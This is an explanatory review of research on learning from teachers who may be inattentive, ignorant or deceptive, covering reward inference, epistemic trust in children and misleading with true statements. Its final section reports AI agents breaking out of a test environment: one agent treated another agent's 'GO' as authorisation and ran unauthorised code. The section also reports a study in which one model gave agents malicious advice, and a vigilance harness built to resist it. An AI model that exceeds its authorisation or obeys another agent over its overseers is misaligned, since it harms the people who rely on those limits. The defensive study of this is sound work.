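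They then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person took turns with an artificial teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final beliefs were closest to the truth when it gave corrections, but the effects were small (0.30 standard deviations better than saying nothing and 0.24 better than giving summaries). When the researchers counted only the improvement from people's own lessons, corrections still did better than saying nothing but not significantly better than summaries.

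Another option is to train people to behave as the robot's model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of examples and a system infers a reward function from their choices. The examples were short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Some systems assume people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Others assume people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. These assumptions can predict different choices, for instance when one vehicle picks up a coin and another heads straight for a distant but much larger prize.

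Showing people either quantity next to the clips made their choices fit the corresponding model better. This is only a proof of concept, because the display requires the reward function that the system is supposed to learn. Training people to estimate the quantity themselves also improved the fit, with ten people in each group. Rewording the question helped only in some cases.

The training did not always carry over to a new task. After training in one grid, people compared clips of a spaceship in another. Those taught to judge by total reward still did so, but the choices of those taught to judge by regret fit the regret model no better than untrained people's choices did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the method and then a new game had tired the regret group.

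Even in the original grid, making people's choices fit the model more closely did not guarantee a better reward function. Training people in total reward made their choices easier to predict, but the reward functions the system learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. When people were trained in regret instead, both the fit and the learned reward functions improved.

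## Telling indifference from neglect

A robot can be wrong about what its owner could have shown, as well as about whether she is teaching. When it sees a photo of the red cup on the tray, it infers that an owner who cared only about place would usually have photographed the blue cup instead. This inference holds only if she had a blue cup and would have thought of it. Preschoolers seem to make a similar allowance, since they explored a toy more widely when the teacher had broken off her lesson.

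Suppose there is an even chance that the owner has forgotten the blue cup at the back of the cupboard. If she has forgotten it and cares only about place, she has to send the photograph of the red cup on the tray. This possibility raises the overall chance that she sends that photograph when she means "on the tray" from 1/4 to 5/8. After one round of reasoning, the robot then assigns a probability of 53% to "both" instead of 67%, and 33% to "on the tray" instead of 17%.

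### Options that a person never considered

Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers. They usually infer that someone who picks one product over another prefers it, but Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that the inference holds only if she also considered the other product. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results may miss the item she would have liked best.

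They show that choices alone can sometimes reveal what a person noticed, assuming that removing an option she overlooked does not change which others she considers. Suppose the owner picks the red cup when red, blue and green cups are out, but picks the green one once the blue cup is gone. If she had overlooked the blue cup, removing it would not have changed her choice. So she had noticed it, and she prefers red to blue. If she still picks red, she may or may not have noticed the blue cup.

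An observer who ignores what someone doesn't know can infer the opposite of what that person prefers. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The researchers simulated people like Alice in three mazes. In one, they could reach their preferred goal without such a shortcut, and they did. In the other two, they couldn't, so they went to the other goal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) confidently inferred that they preferred the other goal.

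A model that inferred both the person's preference and her awareness of shortcuts got it right. The single visit makes sense if she likes that goal but did not know how to reach it in the other two mazes. A hundred people who watched the same routes made judgements much closer to this model's than to standard IRL's.

Inattention can also cause behaviour that standard IRL cannot reproduce by adjusting the reward. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues' *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. The IRL model could include a bonus for driving on ice, but its driver was more erratic and largely avoided the second patch.

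Banerjee and colleagues could estimate how strongly other simulated drivers tended to overlook ice or traffic cones. Estimating this for parked cars was harder, probably because the penalty for a crash was so large that drivers paid attention to the cars whatever their habits. The researchers also gave their model the true reward, so it did not have to infer what the drivers wanted as well as what they noticed.

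People may even leave out something they want because they think it is bound to happen. In an example from Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues' *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She wants to see the city centre on the way but doesn't say so, because she thinks every route goes through it. She has never heard of the metro, which a route planner might choose. The researchers' system works out which places the user may think are unavoidable, tries to include them, and asks the user about any it can't include.

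### When the robot is wrong about the alternatives

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and buys it. The robot assumes she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

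The researchers divide such mistakes into five classes, based on how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the real one and whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They simulated 24 cases of each class in grid worlds containing lava. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, so it is negative when the mistake helped.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
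|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds false options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds false options | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to how well the robot did. When the person could choose the best option, mistakes did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as the reverse pair, because swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain. The proof does not apply to a designer whose mistakes all go in the same direction.

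In B3, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the owner dislikes having the robot on the rug, and steers it across the room to show it the way. Boxes block the way round, so she can take it over either three squares of rug or four, and she chooses three. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that each square loses her a point or gains her one. If it knows about the boxes, it should become 73% sure that she dislikes having it there (under the softmax rule with β = 1).

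Suppose the robot doesn't know about the boxes and assumes that she could have crossed no squares, one or three. She seems to have chosen as much rug as possible, so the robot becomes 96% sure that she likes having it there. Adding the four-square route to its list reduces this only to 88%. If it also adds routes that cross five and six squares, it becomes only 48% sure, because she now seems to have passed up several routes with more rug.

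Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The average gain in A2 is tiny compared with the variation between cases, so avoiding B3 is the better reason to use a large set. But a large set doesn't always prevent a reversal. The robot in the peanut example got every preference backwards because it assumed too many options when the shopper had noticed only one packet.

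### A separate attention weight for each feature

A teacher can also know all her options but fail to control everything she cares about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She wants the cup kept away from a laptop, but she concentrates on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot later passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

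The researchers model her demonstrations as

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a motion, and φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i, such as distance from the laptop, along that motion. The weight θᵢ is how much she cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how reliably her demonstrations reflect it. The usual softmax model has one β for all features, so it treats a feature she handles inconsistently as one she cares little about.

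Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability of a motion. The product is 0.2 whether she cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 2) but pays it little attention (β = 0.1), or cares little (θ = 0.2) and pays full attention (β = 1). She would produce the same demonstrations in both cases, so more of them would only help the robot estimate the product more precisely. When the product is close to zero, the robot can't tell whether θᵢ ≈ 0 (indifference) or βᵢ ≈ 0 (neglect).

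### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Someone carefully keeping a cup upright will hold it at much the same angle every time. To judge how much variation counts as a lot, the researchers simulate demonstrators who pursue a feature and others who ignore it, and record the variance in each case. The robot then considers every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) and picks the one that best explains the observed variances.

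Neglect and indifference both produce high variance, so high variance can't distinguish them. ASQ therefore asks a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drops the rest. This avoids pointless questions about a fork or an apple. But if the owner has an unusual wish, such as keeping the coffee away from the fork, the robot will never ask about it. It also can't ask about anything missing from its list of candidate features.

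Low variance can be misleading too. If the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, every demonstration may pass it at a similar distance, even if the demonstrator never thinks about the laptop. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as one reason demonstrations can be uninformative, but a test for high variance won't detect them. The test also treats features as independent. If a person sits next to the laptop, a demonstrator who avoids the person will also keep a steady distance from the laptop.

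### Asking for another demonstration

Once ASQ has picked out a feature, such as distance to the laptop, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The robot then fits one set of preferences θ to all the demonstrations, but uses different attention weights β for the old and new ones. For the old demonstrations, it gives laptop distance a low β and the other features a high one. For the new ones it does the reverse, so that a tilted cup doesn't count for much when the demonstrator was concentrating on the laptop.

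In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more. ASQ generally learned the true reward faster than methods that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as a version told which features the demonstrator had neglected. Its advantage remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects. But the simulated people neglected features completely and always did what the robot asked, much as ASQ assumes.

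Neglect was sometimes harmless. When the demonstrator ignored the cup's height above the table, the robot still scored well from the start, because motions that were good in the other three respects also happened to keep the cup at a good height.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. In one condition the robot just asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed what it had learned, and in a third it named the feature it was uncertain about. New demonstrations improved the learned reward only in the third condition, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test motions. In the other two, they made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

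Most of that improvement depended on the attention weights, which the researchers normally used only in the third condition. Without them, the demonstrations from that condition reduced the reward by 0.017. With the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the demonstrations that followed, and there is little evidence that it made the demonstrations better.

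The question about distance to the laptop was also ambiguous. Some people kept the cup as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and kept it closer than they had without the prompt.

Asking about a feature can also suggest that it matters. An owner who doesn't mind about the laptop may conclude from the robot's question that laptops must be a hazard, and keep well away from this one. The robot will then give that detour a high attention weight and learn a preference she doesn't have. The study could not detect this, because the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

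### Asking which motion is better

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show what she wants. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two motions and asks which is better.

The robot starts with a prior based on the same diagnosis. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and treats the weights of neglected ones as unknown. It then picks the pair of motions whose comparison it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the laptop, it tends to pick motions that pass the laptop at different distances. It can also tell the person to focus on that feature.

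Across 20 simulated combinations of scene and neglected features, the new method produced on average 13.0% higher reward after five questions than a standard method that kept everything the demonstrations had suggested. The average gain was 11.3% after ten questions, and the largest gain was 30.8%. On a real arm carrying a knife, the standard method brought the knife much closer to a cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, while the new method kept the knife away.

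If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it throws away good information and does worse until the person's answers replace it. Telling people to focus on one feature can also cause problems. If they consider only the laptop, their answers don't show how to balance distance from it against keeping the cup level. In simulations with one neglected feature, this advice helped at first, but performance later declined.

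In a study with twelve people, the new prior and the advice each improved the learned reward, and the two worked best together. The advice also made the questions easier to answer. But the initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the researchers told the robot which feature that person had neglected, so the study did not test the diagnosis. The questions were much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower (17 against 24 out of 100), but the difference was not significant.

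Inattention can also affect answers to these questions. If people choose each of two motions about half the time, they may not care about the difference or they may not have noticed it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, again, only the product of attention and the difference in reward can be inferred from such choices. The follow-up assumes that people notice a feature once the robot has told them to focus on it. If the difference in distance from the laptop is hard to see on a screen, the robot may mistake people's guesses for indifference.

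Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In one dataset, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time revealed a little about the size of the difference, while a single choice revealed almost nothing. This was a test of eyesight with right answers, so response times may be harder to interpret when people are judging what they want.

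## Learning from teachers who may be ignorant or misleading

A demonstrator who forgets about the laptop still wants the robot to succeed. But some teachers don't know the answer, and others want the learner to get it wrong. With such teachers, a learner who reads meaning into the choice of examples is easier to mislead than one who considers only the examples themselves, even if every example is true.

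### Two points close together

In the rectangle game that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths used, a good teacher who can mark two points chooses opposite corners of the rectangle. In a small version on a four-by-four board, 100 rectangles are possible. The teacher marks the second square of the second row and the third square of the third row, and truthfully says that both are inside the rectangle. Sixteen rectangles contain both squares, from a two-by-two block to the whole board.

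| What the learner assumes about the teacher | Belief in the two-by-two block | Belief in the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| She picked squares at random from the board and labelled them | 6% | 6% |
| She picked squares at random from inside the rectangle | 22% | 1.4% |
| She chose them to teach (α = 1, one round of reasoning) | 33% | 0.5% |
| She always chooses the best pair | 100% | 0% |

(The figures start from equal priors and allow the teacher to mark the same square twice.)

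Suppose the rectangle is really the whole board. A careless teacher might mark these two squares, and so might one who wanted to hide the answer. The learner in the first row of the table is unsure whether the rectangle is the small block or the whole board. The learner in the last row is certain of the wrong answer, so it has no reason to ask for a third point.

### Judging the teacher and the lesson together

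Epistemic trust is a learner's estimate of whether a source is both knowledgeable and willing to help. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled how children might make this estimate while learning the names of objects from the same person. Their model has three equations:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s)

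P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

Here s is the object's correct name, ℓ is the name the informant gives, and b is the name she believes is correct. She is either knowledgeable (k = 1) or ignorant (k = 0), and either helpful (h = 1) or unhelpful (h = −1). The first equation applies Bayes' rule to the name and the informant at once. The second sums over everything she might believe, because the child can't see her beliefs. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. The third is the pedagogic teacher's equation with h as the exponent. When h is −1, she favours names that make the child less likely to share her belief.

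Suppose there are four possible names, and the child is at first 60% sure that the informant is knowledgeable and 60% sure that she is helpful. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that a helpful informant always gives the name she believes is correct, and an unhelpful one always gives one of the other three. (In the full model, these are only the more likely choices.) The informant now names an object that the child already knows is a ball.

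| Kind of informant | Before | Chance she says "ball" | After she says "ball" | After she says something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 36% | 1 | 78% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 24% | 0 | 0% | 44% |
| Ignorant and helpful | 24% | 1/4 | 13% | 33% |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 16% | 1/4 | 9% | 22% |

When the informant then names an unfamiliar object, the child should be 84% sure the name is right if the informant named the ball correctly, but only 14% sure if the informant named it incorrectly. The 14% is lower than the 25% expected from a random guess because the inaccurate informant may know the name and be hiding it. The model assumes that children choose between informants in proportion to their chances of being right, so a child who has seen one informant of each kind would ask the accurate one 86% of the time.

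The full model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices in four earlier studies. In a 2007 study by Pasquini and colleagues, children watched two people name familiar objects and then chose which one to ask about a new object. The model predicts a strong preference when one person is always right and the other always wrong, and little or none when one is right 75% of the time and the other 25%. The children's choices followed the same trend.

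The 60% priors in the example fitted best. When the researchers fitted the priors to only one of two studies, the values were similar, but the correlation across both studies fell to 0.72 or 0.63, depending on which study they used. For the other two studies, they set some priors by hand to reflect what the children had been told or already knew.

The same reasoning explains why children side with a majority. Ignorant or unhelpful informants would rarely settle on the same wrong name by chance, so agreement is evidence that a name is correct, assuming the informants have not colluded. If three informants give one name for an unfamiliar object and a fourth gives another, the simplified model assigns a probability of 79% to the majority's name and 12% to the dissenter's.

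### The puppet who always lies

One of the four studies shows why the model needs to include both the teacher's knowledge and the teacher's helpfulness. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) hid a sweet under one of two cups and let a puppet look under both. When the puppet pointed to a cup, four-year-olds always chose it. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet always told lies, about 77% chose the other cup. A child who considered only the puppet's knowledge would have had no reason to switch.

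If a sweet is hidden under one of two cups, a known liar who has seen it is as useful as an honest guide, because the sweet must be under the cup he doesn't point to. He would be less useful if there were four cups, since he would rule out only the one he pointed to.

Three-year-olds kept following the puppet after the warning. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this by raising the prior on helpfulness to 90% and making it harder to shift, which suggests that younger children expect nearly everyone to be helpful. They acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". In *To catch a liar*, Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) add that children who hear only that the puppet doesn't want them to find the sweet do not do as well until age six. Inferring from a motive that an answer will be misleading seems harder than following a warning.

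Children might also avoid inaccurate people without thinking about what those people know. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) argue against this in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, concluding that preschoolers understand how knowledge leads people to act.

### When a bad lesson has a good excuse

A teacher who leaves something out may not have known it. Preschoolers allow for this when they rate teachers, and Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, modelled how adults do so:

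P(α | f, d) ∝ P(d | f, α) × P(α)

Here f is the set of functions the teacher knows, d is the set he demonstrates, and α is his quality as a teacher. Each demonstration takes some effort, so a teacher with α at zero shows as little as possible, while a good one still shows whatever is useful.

The researchers showed 1,024 adults cartoons of someone discovering some or all of a gadget's four functions and then teaching a newcomer. Two functions were useful (it told the time and the weather) and two were not (it beeped and said hello). When two teachers had shown the same two functions, people gave a lower rating to the one who knew all four. Whether a teacher had picked the useful functions affected his rating only if he had left out others he knew. Across 15 versions of the story, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings.

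Participants allowed more fully for a teacher's ignorance after answering questions about what he knew and intended. Each participant rated the teacher before and after these questions. On a seven-point scale, they rated a teacher who had taught the only function he knew 0.77 points higher the second time.

A teacher may also have a good reason to give a false example. Physics teachers often begin with Bohr's model of the atom, which they know is inaccurate. *Talk at CogSci 2026* (2026) explains this by the learner's limited ability to revise beliefs. If a true example would be too much to take in, a helpful teacher should choose whichever example brings the learner closest to the truth. A learner using the epistemic trust model would take the same inaccuracy as a sign of ignorance or ill will.

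### Misleading with the truth

The unhelpful informant in that model gives false names, but people who want to deceive often prefer to say something true. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, asked 96 students how they would reply in situations where the truth was awkward. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Across all the situations, 37% of replies were the full truth, 37% were misleading truths such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", 15% were uninformative, and only 10% were lies.

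Avoiding lies need not make someone less persuasive. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that supports the claim in its title.

Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, built a game in which informants could not lie. Three windows in a row hide one of six ships. A large ship fills all three windows, a medium one fills the left two or the right two, and a small one fills any one window. The informant opens two windows, and the learner bets on whether the third contains ship or water. The researchers modeled the informant with the teacher's equation, setting α to 1 for teaching and −1 for misleading.

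Suppose the left and middle windows both show ship. The ship could be large or medium, so the right window is uncertain. A teacher with a large ship would probably have opened the two end windows, since no other ship fills both. A misleader would probably have avoided opening that pair. After one round of reasoning, the learner should put the chance of ship behind the right window at 43% with a teacher and 55% with a misleader.

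In the first experiment, 32 pairs of students played 48 rounds each, and the learners knew whether their partner was trying to help or to trick them. With a large ship, teachers opened both ends 98% of the time, while misleaders kept one end hidden 99% of the time. Learners bet differently on ambiguous windows depending on whether their partner was a teacher or a misleader, in the direction the model predicts. When their bets are treated as probabilities, learners gave the truth an average of 87% with a teacher and 51% with a misleader.

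The misled learners had therefore allowed for their partner's aims, but they scored hardly better than the 50% they would have got by betting on neither outcome. Betting everything against a medium ship whenever there was any doubt would have averaged 67%, whatever the misleader did, because four of the six ships are not medium.

Teachers and learners also developed codes, as the owner and robot did with two camera angles. No choice of windows identifies a medium ship for certain, so most teachers at first varied which window they hid. Only 3 of 15 teachers hid the same window in each of their first three rounds with such a ship, but 12 did in their last three. Their learners became more accurate on those ships. Only 1 of 14 misleaders settled on a fixed choice, and the misleaders' learners did not improve.

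In a second experiment, learners did not know their partner's aims. The averages were 80% with a teacher and 46% with a misleader, and learners rated teachers more helpful (3.9 against −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10). Their bets on ambiguous windows again shifted as the model predicts, so they worked out something about the partner's intentions from true examples alone. However, the researchers excluded 15 of the 46 pairs, mostly because the learner seemed to have misunderstood the rules.

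### How much truth a misleader has to give away

Misleading someone with a true example is risky for the deceiver, because a suspicious learner can still use the truth in it. Ransom and colleagues studied this risk with a game about buried treasure. A pirate and an explorer both see four maps, but only the pirate knows which is genuine. He must give the explorer a hint by marking a few places where treasure is really buried. He can choose a hint that closely resembles a false map, one that fits all four maps equally well, or one that rules out every map but the genuine one.

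The misleading hint sometimes ruled out one or two maps as well. The more maps it ruled out, the less often people playing the pirate chose it, and they chose the uninformative hint instead. The uninformative hint was the most popular overall in this game, unlike in the questions about awkward situations.

The researchers expected pirates to mislead less when the explorer was suspicious. In their first experiment, with 120 students, they varied how many of the pirate's six crew members were deceivers, a number the explorer supposedly knew. This made no clear difference. In the second, they told participants directly whether the explorer expected the hint to come from a teammate or an opponent, and analysed 76 people's choices. Pirates now chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. A learner's suspicion can therefore discourage attempts to mislead, but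 apparently only if it is obvious to the teacher. The explorer was imaginary, so the study doesn't show whether real explorers would have fallen for the hints.

### What listeners do about it

Ransom and colleagues take the term "epistemic vigilance" from a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues. The term refers to the mental processes people use to reduce the risk of being deceived, such as keeping track of whether a speaker is cooperating.

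People do not always use the tools they have for detecting a misleading teacher. In another version of the rectangle game, Montague and colleagues had students play detectives looking for buried money, with an informant who was either helpful or deceptive. The researchers warned the detectives about both kinds of informant but did not tell them which kind they had. For each rectangle, the detective had five chances to ask for a hint or dig for evidence. Digging where the informant had just pointed would show whether the hint was true.

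| | Helpful informant | Deceptive informant |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that were lies | 7% | 41% |
| Hints far outside the rectangle | 10% | 31% |
| Hints that the detective checked | 28% | 29% |
| Detective's error in drawing the rectangle | 594 pixels | 825 pixels |
| Detective's rating of the informant (1 to 21) | 16.6 | 9.5 |

Detectives checked deceptive informants no more often than helpful ones, and 19 of the 52 never checked a hint. Each check used up one of the five chances, but detectives had twenty rectangles to find, so they could have tested an informant early and benefited later. They nevertheless rated deceptive informants much lower, whether or not they had checked any hints. The average rating of 9.5 was just below the midpoint of 11, which meant no opinion, so many detectives were probably unsure rather than convinced that the informant was lying.

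A speaker's motives can be a better clue to lying than their behaviour. Ransom and colleagues note that people usually do no better than chance at telling liars from honest speakers. In one experiment in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who also knew what each speaker stood to gain were almost always right. But the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, and motives outside the laboratory are rarely so clear.

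A listener can also stop reading meaning into a speaker's choices without suspecting ill will. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes experiments in which people follow instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally look at the tall cup sooner if a short one is also in view, because a speaker has little reason to say "tall" unless there is something to contrast it with.

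Grodner and Sedivy (2011) found no sign of this inference when the speaker misnamed objects and gave needless descriptions, and the experimenters told listeners that the speaker had an impairment that affected language. Gardner and colleagues (2021) did not tell listeners about an impairment, and the speaker's odd behaviour alone was enough to make the effect undetectable. In the teaching equations, this corresponds to listeners lowering α to about zero. They still accepted that "tall" described the cup, but no longer considered why the speaker had said it.

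Listeners also judge why a speaker left something out. In a study by Fairchild and colleagues that Wu and Cai cite, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. People attributed this to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native. Politics may have a similar influence. PsyPost's *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* reports evidence that trust in a speaker affects whether people take "some" to mean "not all".

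### What suspicion costs

Suppose a visitor who may be playing a trick sends the household robot the ambiguous photograph of the red cup on the tray. With equal priors, a robot that expects a teacher gives "both" a probability of 67% after one round. A misleader who cared only about place would send this photograph three times out of four, because it leaves a literal robot least sure of the answer. If the robot knows the visitor is a misleader, it should give "both" a probability of only 40%.

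If the robot thinks a teacher and a misleader are equally likely, the two possibilities cancel out and its belief is 50%, the same as if the photograph had been picked at random from those that fit. This protects the robot from the trick, but it also means the robot learns nothing from a real teacher's choice.

Learning is harder still if the learner must be ready for the worst possible teacher. In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues discuss a 1967 proof by Gold that a learner can't master a language from example sentences if the language belongs to a sufficiently broad class. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the sentences. Two years later, Horning showed that learning is considerably easier if the sentences are random.

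*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares trusting and vigilant listeners in a model of selective truth-telling. In one example, an investigator paid by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most didn't.

Suppose a good drug helps 70% of patients, a bad one helps 30%, and the listener is undecided about which this is. The investigator describes one patient who improved. If she picked the patient at random, the listener should now be 70% sure that the drug is good. If she had ten patients to choose from and would have described one who improved whenever she could, the listener should be only 51% sure, because even with a bad drug there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten would improve. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested a theory of this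 kind, in which an informed sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Their experiment confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

In Fang and colleagues' model, listeners who assume that the speaker wants to inform them learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to manipulate. Vigilant listeners, who consider what else the speaker could have said, learn more slowly but get closer to the truth, even when the speaker cares only about persuading them.

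Someone who doubts a source can find out for herself, though that has its own drawbacks. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied this choice in a game where players look for treasure behind coloured barriers. Only one wizard of each colour has the amulet that opens barriers of that colour, and the player doesn't know which wizard it is. At each step, the player can move or watch another character move. In three of the four experiments, the other characters know where the amulets are, though they may be after different treasure. In the fourth, one of the two other characters is a novice.

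The best model compares the effort of searching alone with the expected effort of watching first, given what the other character probably wants and knows. Its predictions of how long people watched correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 or more in every experiment. Models that left out either the effort or the other character's goals and knowledge did much worse. When the wizards were close by, for instance, people hardly watched, because searching alone took little effort. None of the characters was trying to mislead anyone, so players only had to allow for ignorance and different goals.

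### Vigilance in language models

AI agents that act on advice from other agents face the same trade-off. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

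The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. In four tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites that also carried viruses. In ten, it had to pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam. In the other ten, it had to choose the one code change that safely fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and sent the agent suggestions. The researchers told GPT-5 either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. Unlike Warner and colleagues' misleaders, GPT-5 could make false claims.

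Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. An agent's success without advice did not reliably predict how well it withstood malicious advice.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The agents could usually tell good suggestions from malicious ones when asked, so the researchers attribute the failures to naive trust rather than an inability to judge the advice.

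They tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that suggestions might be helpful or manipulative. The other, a "vigilance harness", has the model choose an action without seeing the advice, and separately rate the action that the adviser suggests. It then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, using the rating v:

P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

λ_new = λ + ½|v| × (P − λ)

The first line is Bayes' rule, and the second moves λ part of the way towards the result. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

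Trust, λ, begins at 0.5. If τ is 0.7 and each of an adviser's suggestions earns a rating of 0.6, λ rises to 0.59, 0.67 and then 0.73, so the agent starts to follow the adviser only at the third suggestion. A first suggestion would need a rating of about 0.9 for the agent to follow it. This is a strict requirement in the shopping and coding tasks, where the agent makes only one decision.

The average results show what each remedy gained and lost:

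| Protection | Tasks solved with malicious advice | Tasks solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

Compared with no protection, the harness raises the success rate by 36 percentage points when the advice is malicious and lowers it by 17 when the advice is good, so it does better on average unless more than about 68% of advisers are helpful. An agent that ignored all advice would solve 71% of the tasks, which is better than the harness unless at least 61% of advisers are helpful. The harness is therefore the best of the three policies on average only when about 61% to 68% of advisers are helpful. Robinson and colleagues attribute the loss with good advice partly to the agents' high success rate without advice, which leaves them little to gain by listening.

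Robinson and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested whether language models take a speaker's incentives into account. The models did this well in controlled settings but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.
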